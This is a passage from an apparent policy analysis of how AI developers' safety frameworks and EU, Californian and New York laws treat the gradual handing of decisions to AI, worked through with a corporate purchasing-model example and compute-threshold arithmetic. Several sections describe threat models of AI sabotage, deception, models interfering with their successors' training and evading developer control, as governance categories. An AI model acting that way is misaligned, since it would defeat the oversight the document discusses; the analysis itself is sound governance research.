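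The purchasing model would easily meet the first condition by the third year. It might meet the second, if access to company payments counts as access to sensitive assets, and a frontier model might well be capable of some deception. It would still fall short of the threshold, because no plausible act of sabotage through purchase approvals leads to a global catastrophe. Reliance matters in this row only because it gives a treacherous system more opportunities, so a rise in reliance from 2% to 70% doesn't count as a danger if the system is honest.

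Anthropic expects the row to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Later it might apply to systems in government and other high-stakes settings. Anthropic's assessments so far also put internal use first. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats the row as a question of misalignment and judges catastrophic harm from customers' use unlikely compared with harm from the company's internal use.

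Even if the purchasing model crossed the threshold, the remedies would not suit the problem. Anthropic promises that its Risk Reports will describe the model's capabilities and tendencies, the company's monitoring and the overall risk. It also recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not commit sabotage, based on measures such as code review, restricted access and evidence that the model does not deceive people. A developer could make that argument for the purchasing model even though the firms had lost the staff who could do the work without it.

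The row also contains no number, and no single developer could supply the most useful one. Anthropic can count its own customers' requests, but not how many of the answers a manager reads. If the firms had split their business among five developers, each developer would see only its own share.

Other parts of the policy now leave more room for structural risks. "Catastrophic risk" now refers to the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, including "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and no longer requires direct damage. Gradual disempowerment would fit this definition if it turned out as badly as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Anthropic must also explain in its Risk Reports how it chose the threats it assesses, so outside critics can ask why delegation is missing. The reports cover every publicly deployed model, so an old model whose use has grown comes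 up for review even if it hasn't changed.

After adding a threat to the list, a company would still have to decide how to respond to it. If Anthropic withdrew its model from firms that had stopped reviewing purchases, those firms could buy a similar one from a competitor. Anthropic's argument about collective action applies here at least as strongly as it does to weapons.

### Delegation inside the laboratory

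The row on automated research comes closer to measuring delegation, although only within AI development. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also do so if AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, provided that automation is plausibly one of the reasons and further acceleration is likely. Doubling means that aggregate AI capabilities advance as much in one year as they would previously have advanced in two. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not necessarily be enough.

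The first of these tests still concerns what models could do, whether or not anyone uses them that way. The second tracks a trend across several generations of models, which can't be observed by testing just one.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told American securities regulators in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about the direction of the company's research and the second is about one model.

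A scaling policy can therefore respond to a process that is larger than any one model. Anthropic can do this because it employs the researchers, runs the models and knows how quickly its own work is progressing. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical development activity and search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. Neither Anthropic nor any other developer can observe an insurer's claims department this closely.

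Some of the remaining duties still depend on a particular model. For example, the company must get external review of a heavily redacted Risk Report when the report covers a model that crosses the research threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but no single model has, it isn't clear when such a duty begins.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI was more explicit than Anthropic about how it decides which dangers to include. Its April 2025 framework has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability qualifies only if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a similar policy from Meta. The table shows how they apply to a slow transfer of decisions to AI across an economy.

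| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Slow delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI makes possible | Arguable. Kulveit and colleagues describe a pathway, but much delegation needs no frontier model. |
| Measurable | Capability evaluations that closely track the potential for the harm | Fails. The share of unreviewed decisions is measurable, but it isn't a capability. |
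| Severe | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Possible for a failure that many firms share. Lost influence is hard to express in deaths or dollars. |
| Net new | An outcome that was out of reach with the tools of 2021, at that scale, for that actor or at that cost | Probably passes because of the scale. |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can put right | Not instantaneous. Irremediable only if people could not take the decisions back. |

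Slow delegation most clearly fails OpenAI's measurability criterion, which requires an evaluation of what a model can do, with a result that rises and falls with the danger. In the purchasing case, the model's capabilities stay constant for three years while the danger grows, so no capability score could track the danger, however good the test. A statistical office could get a usable figure by asking firms every year how many purchases they approve without review, but that figure would not measure the model's capabilities.

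Severity poses a different problem, because a count of deaths or economic damage would miss a harm that many people would call very serious. If an economy handed most of its decisions to AI, its citizens might lose their influence over it even as it became richer.

The last criterion, that the outcome is irremediable, depends on the most disputed claim in the debate about gradual disempowerment, which is that the loss of influence would be permanent. Delegation meets the criterion if that claim is true, but not if societies could retrain staff and restore human review. OpenAI could make this judgement before the harm occurs, because the criterion concerns the nature of the outcome, but it would have to take a position on a question for which there is hardly any evidence.

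There is a reasonable case for such a criterion. The best chance to prevent a sudden or irreversible harm is before release, when the developer can act, whereas a harm that builds slowly gives other people time to notice and respond. This reasoning holds only if somebody is watching and responding remains practical. In the purchasing case, no firm can see the total, and going back gets harder every year.

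OpenAI also keeps a list of "Research Categories" for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm. One of them is long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, when those actions would be enough to realise a serious threat such as a cyberattack. A model delegated months of invoice processing without human direction would not qualify on that basis alone.

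Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, compared the whole framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks drawn from many published classifications. They also sorted OpenAI's wording by whether it demands, encourages or merely allows an action. They found that the framework calls for the evaluation of only a small minority of the risks in the catalogue. The low share is not a fault in itself, because the catalogue includes matters such as privacy and discrimination that a company may handle under other policies. But it does mean that the framework is not a general account of what OpenAI considers dangerous.

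Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the April 2025 version, and it does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. A break-in and a model with exceptional hacking skills prompted the rewrite, and neither is a particular reason to expect new rules about delegation.

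### The removal of persuasion

Before April 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk alongside weapons and hacking. The *GPT-4o System Card* rated the persuasiveness of the model's text as marginally inside the "medium" risk band. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would handle persuasion outside the framework.

OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion did not fit the company's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems it raised "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". The company said it would continue to forbid the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigate influence operations and study how persuasive its models are. It also supported state legislation on labelling the origin of digital content and helped run C2PA, an industry group working on the same problem.

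Developers rarely explain, as OpenAI does here, that a danger lies beyond their model-level policy because the remedy is social. OpenAI has a good argument. If it had withheld a persuasive model, campaigners could have used a competitor's, and voters would have been no safer. A ban on campaigning can also apply to every model the company sells, including those that would score below any threshold. And a company that promises to delay a release over persuasion needs to know what safeguard would allow the release to go ahead. That is much less clear for persuasion than for weapons, because people want models to be convincing when they explain medicine or teach mathematics.

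But the need for a society-wide solution is a poor reason to stop measuring persuasion. Whoever is responsible for that solution would want to know how persuasive each new model is, and the developer can find out before anyone else. For its Tracked Categories, OpenAI promises to test every covered model and publish information about the results. It also promises to keep studying persuasion, but with no schedule for testing or publication and no threshold at which it must act. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to its Research Categories, which still commit it to developing threat models and tests, but chose not to do the same for persuasion.

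OpenAI had already produced a rating, so measurement was not an obvious obstacle. But a rating of this kind may not reflect the harm accurately. If a campaigner set up a chatbot to slant its everyday answers slightly for months, a test of how well the model argues in a single open debate might badly overestimate or underestimate the effect on the chatbot's users.

A model's ability to persuade can be measured, but it does not necessarily correspond closely to the harm, which also depends on how people encounter the argument and how many of them use the chatbot. OpenAI's measurability criterion requires a close correspondence, so the company could have argued that persuasion failed it. The reasons it gave instead were severity and the need for societal solutions.

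A gradual effect like this needs a different kind of study. Researchers could follow the chatbot's users for several months and compare their opinions with those of people who used an unslanted version, without first converting the effect into a model score.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, addressed severe risks from powerful capabilities "at the model level" and set thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation. This level covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result.

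The two companies had access to much the same research, so the evidence alone did not settle either decision. DeepMind's choice shows that a developer can include a danger whose effects spread through society, provided it describes the danger as a model capability that someone could misuse. Manipulation fits that description fairly well because it involves a manipulator and victims. The purchasing case has no equivalent of the manipulator, since the finance directors are following good figures and the model is doing what they ask.

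Version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework (April 2026) mentions structural risks only as something that automated AI research may worsen. This is consistent with the technical plan by Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, which left structural risks to other institutions. The connection is reasonable, because if AI systems speed up AI research, firms and governments will have less time to adapt to each new generation of models. A developer can give them more time by delaying such a system. The delay would not affect models already on sale, and firms could keep delegating more of their decisions to those models in the meantime.

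## Training-compute thresholds

A legislature has to define in advance which companies a law covers. In 2023 and 2024, American and European lawmakers based this definition on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Heim and Koessler defend this choice in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Training compute is a single number that a developer can easily calculate from the model's design or from hardware records. The developer can also estimate it before training starts, so a law can require precautions during the training run itself, such as protection against theft. The company that supplies the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model or its data. The threshold is difficult to evade because a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a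 worse model. Capability tests lack these advantages. They can't be run until there is a model to test, and a developer could design its model to do badly on a known benchmark.

The threshold also limits the law to a few rich firms. An Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so a run of 10^26 operations would keep more than 500,000 of them busy for a week. Heim and Koessler estimate that this much computation would cost about $70 million, assuming a low rental price and leaving out staff and earlier experiments.

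### A worked example

The standard estimate of training compute is:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 2N operations. Training also involves calculating how to adjust every parameter, which takes roughly another 4N operations per token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should count only the parameters in use.

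For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the European threshold of 10^25 and below 10^26, the figure that the US government chose in 2023 and California uses now.

Once the model is in use, each token takes only the 2N operations, or about 8 × 10^11 for this model. After 45 trillion tokens, the model has used as much computation in operation as it did in training. Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, so a model of any size reaches this point after processing three times as many tokens as it was trained on. The table assumes that firms use the model to approve purchases and that each purchase takes 3,000 tokens.

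| Tokens processed | Purchases | Operations in use | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | about 330,000 | 8 × 10^20 | 1/45,000 |
| 45 trillion | 15 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | equal |
| 1 quadrillion | about 330 billion | 8 × 10^26 | 22 times |

The thresholds apply only to training compute, so the model has the same legal status in every row. Its use grows a millionfold from the first row to the last, where it takes eight times as many operations as the training threshold in California's law.

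### The executive order of October 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A company that planned to train a model above the relevant threshold had to notify the federal government, report how it protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order did not require the model to pass any test. Heim and Koessler thought the reporting duty would still lead companies to take precautions, because they would not want to look irresponsible to the regulator. The general threshold was meant for future models, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model that met it.

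The order dealt with workers and competition through studies and guidance. It directed the Council of Economic Advisers to report on AI's effects on the labour market. The Secretary of Labor had to report on how federal agencies could support workers who lost their jobs to AI, and publish principles for employers. On competition, it directed agencies to use their existing powers and encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its own.

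None of these instructions had a numerical trigger. A developer that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to file a report, but no level of job losses or market concentration obliged anyone to act. This was defensible in 2023, since nobody knew which statistic would show that firms were handing decisions to AI, and a government can't set a trigger for something it doesn't measure. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025.

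### The thresholds in force

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer may try to show that the model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as their number of business users.

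California's threshold is 10^26 operations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. A developer above the threshold is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill says that developers who meet only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report, while large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The report is due by the time a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. Wider use of an unchanged model does not require a new report.

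New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A Michigan bill would set its threshold in dollars instead of computing operations. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill's two conditions are total spending of at least $100 million over the previous year and spending of at least $5 million on one model.

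California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple it is to determine whether the law applies, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour training compute over any measure of use, since nobody knows before training how many people will use a model.

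### Whether compute tracks capability

Critics of these thresholds usually object that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and Heim and Koessler concede much of this. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Lower loss tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk. Because each of these links is loose, Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk and want regulators to use it only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would get a closer look, and capability tests would then determine which safeguards it needed. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which start with a check of whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and include a thorough study only if it does.

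Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast, so the thresholds could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the thresholds' limited purpose, which was to filter models for testing. This is a good reply only if the thresholds catch the models that most need testing, and recent evidence makes that doubtful.

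In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected benchmark results for more than 5,000 openly available language models and found that the model size needed for an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also simulated the computation needed for fraud, disinformation and similar campaigns, and found that consumer hardware could handle nearly all of them. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to the benchmarks, and that nobody has fully proved that models this small could carry out the campaigns.

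However, by the formula above, a model with a tenth of the parameters still takes as many operations to train if it is trained on ten times the data. Using it takes only a tenth of the computation. This may matter more for delegation than for the misuse that Puri studied, because it makes a task such as checking invoices cheaper to hand over.

Anthropic gave more direct evidence on training compute in December 2026, when its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, relayed a clarification that the figure included the later stages of training, so California's broad way of counting would not put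 these models over the threshold.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler described models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations as the current frontier and noted that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, even a developer at the bottom of the range would have passed 10^26 within two years. Anthropic reached the 2026 frontier with less than 10^26. It may still count as a frontier developer in California if at least one of its models exceeded that threshold. But the transparency report is required only for frontier models, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not qualify.

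California could lower its threshold. Heim and Koessler warn that this creates a dilemma, because the better algorithms that justify a lower threshold also let smaller organisations reach it, which raises costs for them and the regulator. California's revenue condition reduces this problem by exempting small developers from the heaviest duties. Lowering the threshold far enough to cover Puri's small models would be much harder. Puri found that ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures, needed more computation than the harmful campaigns did.

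Developers have also discussed replacing compute with loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss falls with better algorithms as well as more compute, so the proposal would address part of the problem shown by Kaplan's figures. Kaplan welcomed it but pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

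### Whether capability tracks delegation

These repairs would make a threshold better at finding capable models. They would do much less to address the structural risk from widespread delegation, even if a regulator could measure capability perfectly.

Heim and Koessler expect people to use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, which would make failures more harmful. If that is right, a compute threshold would at least identify the models people are most likely to delegate to. They add that more capable models may also fail less often, and that there isn't enough evidence to tell which effect is larger. Both effects are present in the purchasing case, where the error rate falls and reliance rises.

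The connection between a model's training compute and how much is delegated to it is weaker than it looks, because firms care about cost as well as capability. A model with a tenth of the parameters needs about a tenth of the computation per token, so a firm making millions of routine decisions has good reason to use the smallest model that does the job. The most capable model might be used mainly by researchers and programmers, while firms use a cheaper one that falls below every threshold for routine decisions such as approving purchases.

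Compute thresholds also impose duties on whoever trains a model. The insurers and ministries that decide how much to delegate to AI usually don't train models, so even a lower threshold would not cover them. If the purchasing model exceeded the threshold, its developer would have to report on the model's safety, but the firms using it would not have to disclose whether anyone still reviewed their purchases.

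Heim and Koessler argue that many risks come from how people use a model, and that lawmakers should regulate those risks at the point of use. In their view, most AI rules should not depend on training compute. So they would probably not object to a compute threshold that fails to cover delegation, provided some other rule covers it.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) saw a gap in their November 2024 draft of *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, which defined the risks it covered by what a model could do for a malicious user. After workshops with outside experts, they added harms, including large-scale workplace automation and discrimination, that build up as AI systems take on work in critical fields. They expected the most likely insidious risks to come from this cumulative effect, but their recommendations remained mainly for model developers and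 regulators.

### Counting use instead

The European Union's Digital Services Act already sets a usage threshold for online platforms and search engines. Those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks they create. Heim and Koessler suggest something similar for AI, combining training compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models. They rate the number of users as easy to measure and hard to disguise, but say it cannot serve as a first filter because nobody knows it early enough.

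A late count is less of a drawback for delegation, because the risk develops after release. But users are the wrong thing to count. A 45-million-user threshold would cover a chatbot that 50 million people consult about recipes and miss a purchasing model with 10,000 corporate customers, even though the purchasing model might make far more decisions without review. The count also wouldn't change if a customer went from delegating one purchase in fifty to delegating nearly all of them.

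Unlike training compute, inference compute, the computation used to run a model after training, rises with the amount of work the model does. Developers could count it, and cloud companies could count some of it for them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log all its computation in hours of chip time, labeled as research, internal use or service to customers. They argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has already published figures on how it divides its computing power.

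Dean and Larsen want these records to slow down research on more capable models, and they don't object to heavy use. In their example, a slowdown cuts capabilities research from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, while the share for serving customers rises from at most 34% to 51%. If total computing power stayed the same, the slowdown would leave more of it for customers, who could use it to delegate more. The same records could support a threshold on inference compute, but that threshold would have to trigger a different response.

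A threshold on inference compute would still miss the shift from assistance to delegation. Suppose every firm already sends all its purchase requests to the model for a recommendation, and the share of firms that act on the answer without review rises from 2% to 70%. The model processes the same number of tokens as before, so its inference compute doesn't change. Inference compute can also rise when delegation does not, for example if a new version of the model writes longer reasoning before each answer. It can fall while firms delegate more if they switch to a smaller model.

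Heim and Koessler sensibly argue that the cruder a measure is, the milder the duty it triggers should be. A developer whose inference compute passed some level might have to ask its largest business customers, for instance, how many of the model's decisions a person still reviews. A limit on use would be much harder to justify based on the same figure, because it would apply equally to firms that check every answer and firms that check none.

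## How European and Californian law define the harm

A law's compute threshold determines which developers it covers, and a separate definition determines which harms those developers must look for. The European Union's AI Act defines harm broadly enough to include effects on society as a whole. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) limits it to a few kinds of disaster. Neither definition fits a slow transfer of decisions to AI, though the European one comes much closer.

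### Society as a whole

Article 3 of the AI Act defines systemic risk in three parts. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build on one another's products.

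The second and third parts fit widespread delegation well. In the purchasing case, a blind spot in one model reaches seven in ten firms, and if an economy can't take back the decisions it has delegated, that is an effect on society as a whole. *Recital 110*, one of the introductory passages that explain the Act, lists examples of systemic risk that include disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes and economic security. It also treats the risk as growing with both a model's capabilities and its reach.

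The first part is the obstacle, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The purchasing model might meet it in the first year, but by the third year better models exist and the purchasing model has not changed. The argument that it has high-impact capabilities has therefore become weaker over the same period in which reliance on it rose from 2% to 70%.

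The Act's presumption based on training compute reduces this problem, because a model's training compute doesn't fall as the model ages. But a developer that remains covered only has to address risks specific to advanced capabilities, and the wording leaves unclear whether the purchasing risk qualifies. A lawyer could argue that it does, since firms would not have delegated to a worse model, or that it doesn't, since a cheaper and less capable model could have produced the same dependence.

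### Designation by reach

*Article 51* also lets the European Commission bring under the rules a model that has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the high-impact models. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

Several of the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act concern the model itself, such as its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. Two concern its users. One is the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no threshold. The other is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market, which the Act presumes once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union.

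A model with 10,000 business users doesn't automatically pose systemic risk in the legal sense. That number meets only one criterion, and *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of all the criteria. Others may matter more in a given case, and the European Commission notes in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

This criterion is the closest the European rules for general-purpose models come to a usage threshold. A purchasing model with 10,000 corporate customers would just reach it if they were all established in the Union. But the criterion counts the businesses that have access to a model and, like any count of users, doesn't measure how much each of them delegates. Five rival models with 9,000 business users each would all fall short, even if together they handled most of a country's purchasing.

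Designation also has a limited effect, because the systemic risks that a designated developer must assess and reduce are still defined by their link to high-impact capabilities. If the Commission designated the purchasing model because of its reach, the developer might argue that it had met its duties by testing the model for hacking skills and knowledge of weapons.

The Commission must update the thresholds and add indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Article 51 gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might require an update. Both affect how developers make capable models, so the Commission would need other grounds for adding an indicator of how heavily firms rely on a model.

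### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show they comply. Independent experts wrote it in several drafts. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination.

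Raman and colleagues cited the second draft, of 19 December 2024, as one reason for including the cumulative effects of deployment in their own recommendations. The third draft, of March 2025, narrowed the Code by moving large-scale discrimination to a list of risks that developers could consider but did not have to assess. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary.

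The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a law firm's guide. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might apply it. The developer first reviews a wide range of risks, including risks to economic security and from concentration of power. It then selects some of them for full analysis. It always selects four:

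- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

The developer selects further risks by judging whether they stem from the model's advanced capabilities, how much they could affect society, how quickly they develop, and how easily people could remedy them. It must also explain in its published documentation why it included or excluded each one.

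Slow delegation could pass this selection. The factors METR's template lists for the developer to consider include the number of users, a lack of oversight and interactions with other AI systems, and the first two change a great deal in the purchasing case. The next step is harder because the developer has to divide each selected risk into tiers based on what the model can do. A developer that selected economic dependence would have to name a level of capability at which dependence becomes unacceptable. OpenAI's measurability criterion creates the same difficulty.

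Of the four mandatory risks, loss of control seems the most relevant to the purchasing case. METR describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The firms can all still shut the model down, but they no longer have another way to do their purchasing. A test of whether the model obeys a shutdown command would not reveal that.

METR also notes in the template that extensive outside use of a model's AI research abilities may be desirable because it could reduce the concentration of power. This is a useful objection to treating wide use as a danger in itself, since a developer that restricted access to limit dependence might leave a few companies with an even greater advantage.

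### One use at a time

The AI Act began as a law about uses of AI, and lawmakers later added rules for general-purpose models. Its opening article, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, still lists the requirements for "high-risk AI systems" separately from those rules. The high-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

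These rules deal with delegation more directly than anything else in the Act. The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively and stay aware of their tendency to trust its output automatically. The "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer or bank, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A ministry that used AI to sort benefit applications and stopped rereading the rejected ones might well breach this duty, and an inspector could find out by asking who reviews the decisions.

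But the duties apply only to listed uses, and approving ordinary business purchases isn't one of them. The Act classifies a system largely by its intended purpose, which the developer specifies in its instructions and sales material. A "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change to the system, can require a new assessment. Under these rules, wider adoption of an unchanged system for the same purpose wouldn't change its classification or require a new assessment.

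Even for listed uses, the Act checks each application separately. Suppose every lender in a country uses an AI system that wrongly rejects one in 200 creditworthy applicants. If the systems make independent mistakes, a creditworthy applicant who tries three lenders has a one in 8 million chance of being rejected by all three. If all the lenders use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, one in 200 creditworthy applicants can't borrow from anyone. An inspector checking any single lender would find the same 0.5% error rate in both cases.

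Each lender might also have appointed a competent overseer, so all of them could comply with the high-risk rules. Those rules do not require anyone to add up the decisions, find out how many depend on one model, or check whether the lenders could still assess applicants without it.

The Act has one concept that adds up harm across borders, the "widespread infringement", which harms the collective interests of people in several member states. However, it requires an act or omission contrary to Union law, and the lenders in this example may not have broken any law.

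Enforcement is at an early stage. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. The high-risk rules, the part of the Act that comes closest to regulating delegation, were also due to apply from August 2026. According to DLA Piper, the Commission did not publish draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk until 19 May 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, then postponed the rules for uses such as hiring and credit until December 2027, so in late 2026 they do not yet bind employers and banks that delegate these decisions to AI.

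### A single incident

California's definition is much narrower. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property or loss of property. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

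1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acts without meaningful human oversight and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The second item makes a lack of human oversight part of the definition. Approving an invoice without review meets that requirement, but the conduct must also be a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime, and approving an invoice is neither.

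A dishonest supplier is a harder case. The $200 billion fraud against ten million firms would be two hundred times California's damage figure. The ten million payments would first have to count as a single incident, and a lawyer could argue that they do because the supplier used one trick. But the supplier committed the theft by deceiving the model, so the model did none of the three listed things. The firms' inability to go back to human buyers is even further from the definition, since it involves no incident.

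The single-incident wording came late. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood in July, gives an earlier version, under which the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". That version would have settled the question about the supplier's payments. It would still not have covered the fraud, because the model would have needed to use a dangerous capability from a similar list. During the same period, legislators widened the definition in one respect by lowering the casualty figure from 100 people to 50.

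The final law also explicitly excludes some harms. Lawful activity of the federal government doesn't count as a source of catastrophic risk, so the law could exclude harm from a federal agency that lawfully handed its decisions to AI. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage to property.

SB 53 addresses delegation only within AI companies. A large frontier developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a frontier model extensively in its own work. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. This reporting duty applies before any harm occurs, but only to risks that meet the law's definition of catastrophic. No similar duty applies to an insurer or a purchasing department.

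### The vetoed bill and the New York law

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2024, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024). Its definition of "critical harm" included mass casualties from weapons and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from certain crimes by a model under limited human oversight. The harm did not have to come from a single incident, and the cyberattacks could come in a series. The definition also covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

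This last clause made the bill more flexible than SB 53. If hospitals had delegated their purchasing to the same flawed model, and many of them had run out of medicines over several months, the harm might have qualified. If ordinary firms had become unable to buy office supplies without AI, that probably would not have threatened public safety.

SB 1047 also accounted for the possibility that people might come to depend on a model. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. A regulator concerned with delegation would ask whether a shutdown could disrupt firms in general. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 does not require developers to maintain a shutdown capability.

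New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition of critical harm. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* summarises it as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come through a weapon of mass destruction or through conduct by a model that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

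New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text from the New York State Senate uses California's figures and "single incident" wording. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states now share a definition of catastrophic risk. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

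The amendment also creates an oversight office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The department is therefore well placed to learn how much work an insurer has given to AI, but under the RAISE Act the new office oversees the developers of frontier models.

The table shows how the definitions apply to two harms from the purchasing case if the model is advanced enough for each law to cover its developer.

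| Law | A supplier defrauds millions of firms through a shared blind spot | Firms can no longer return to human buyers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Arguable. The scale fits, but the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. | Arguable for the same reason. |
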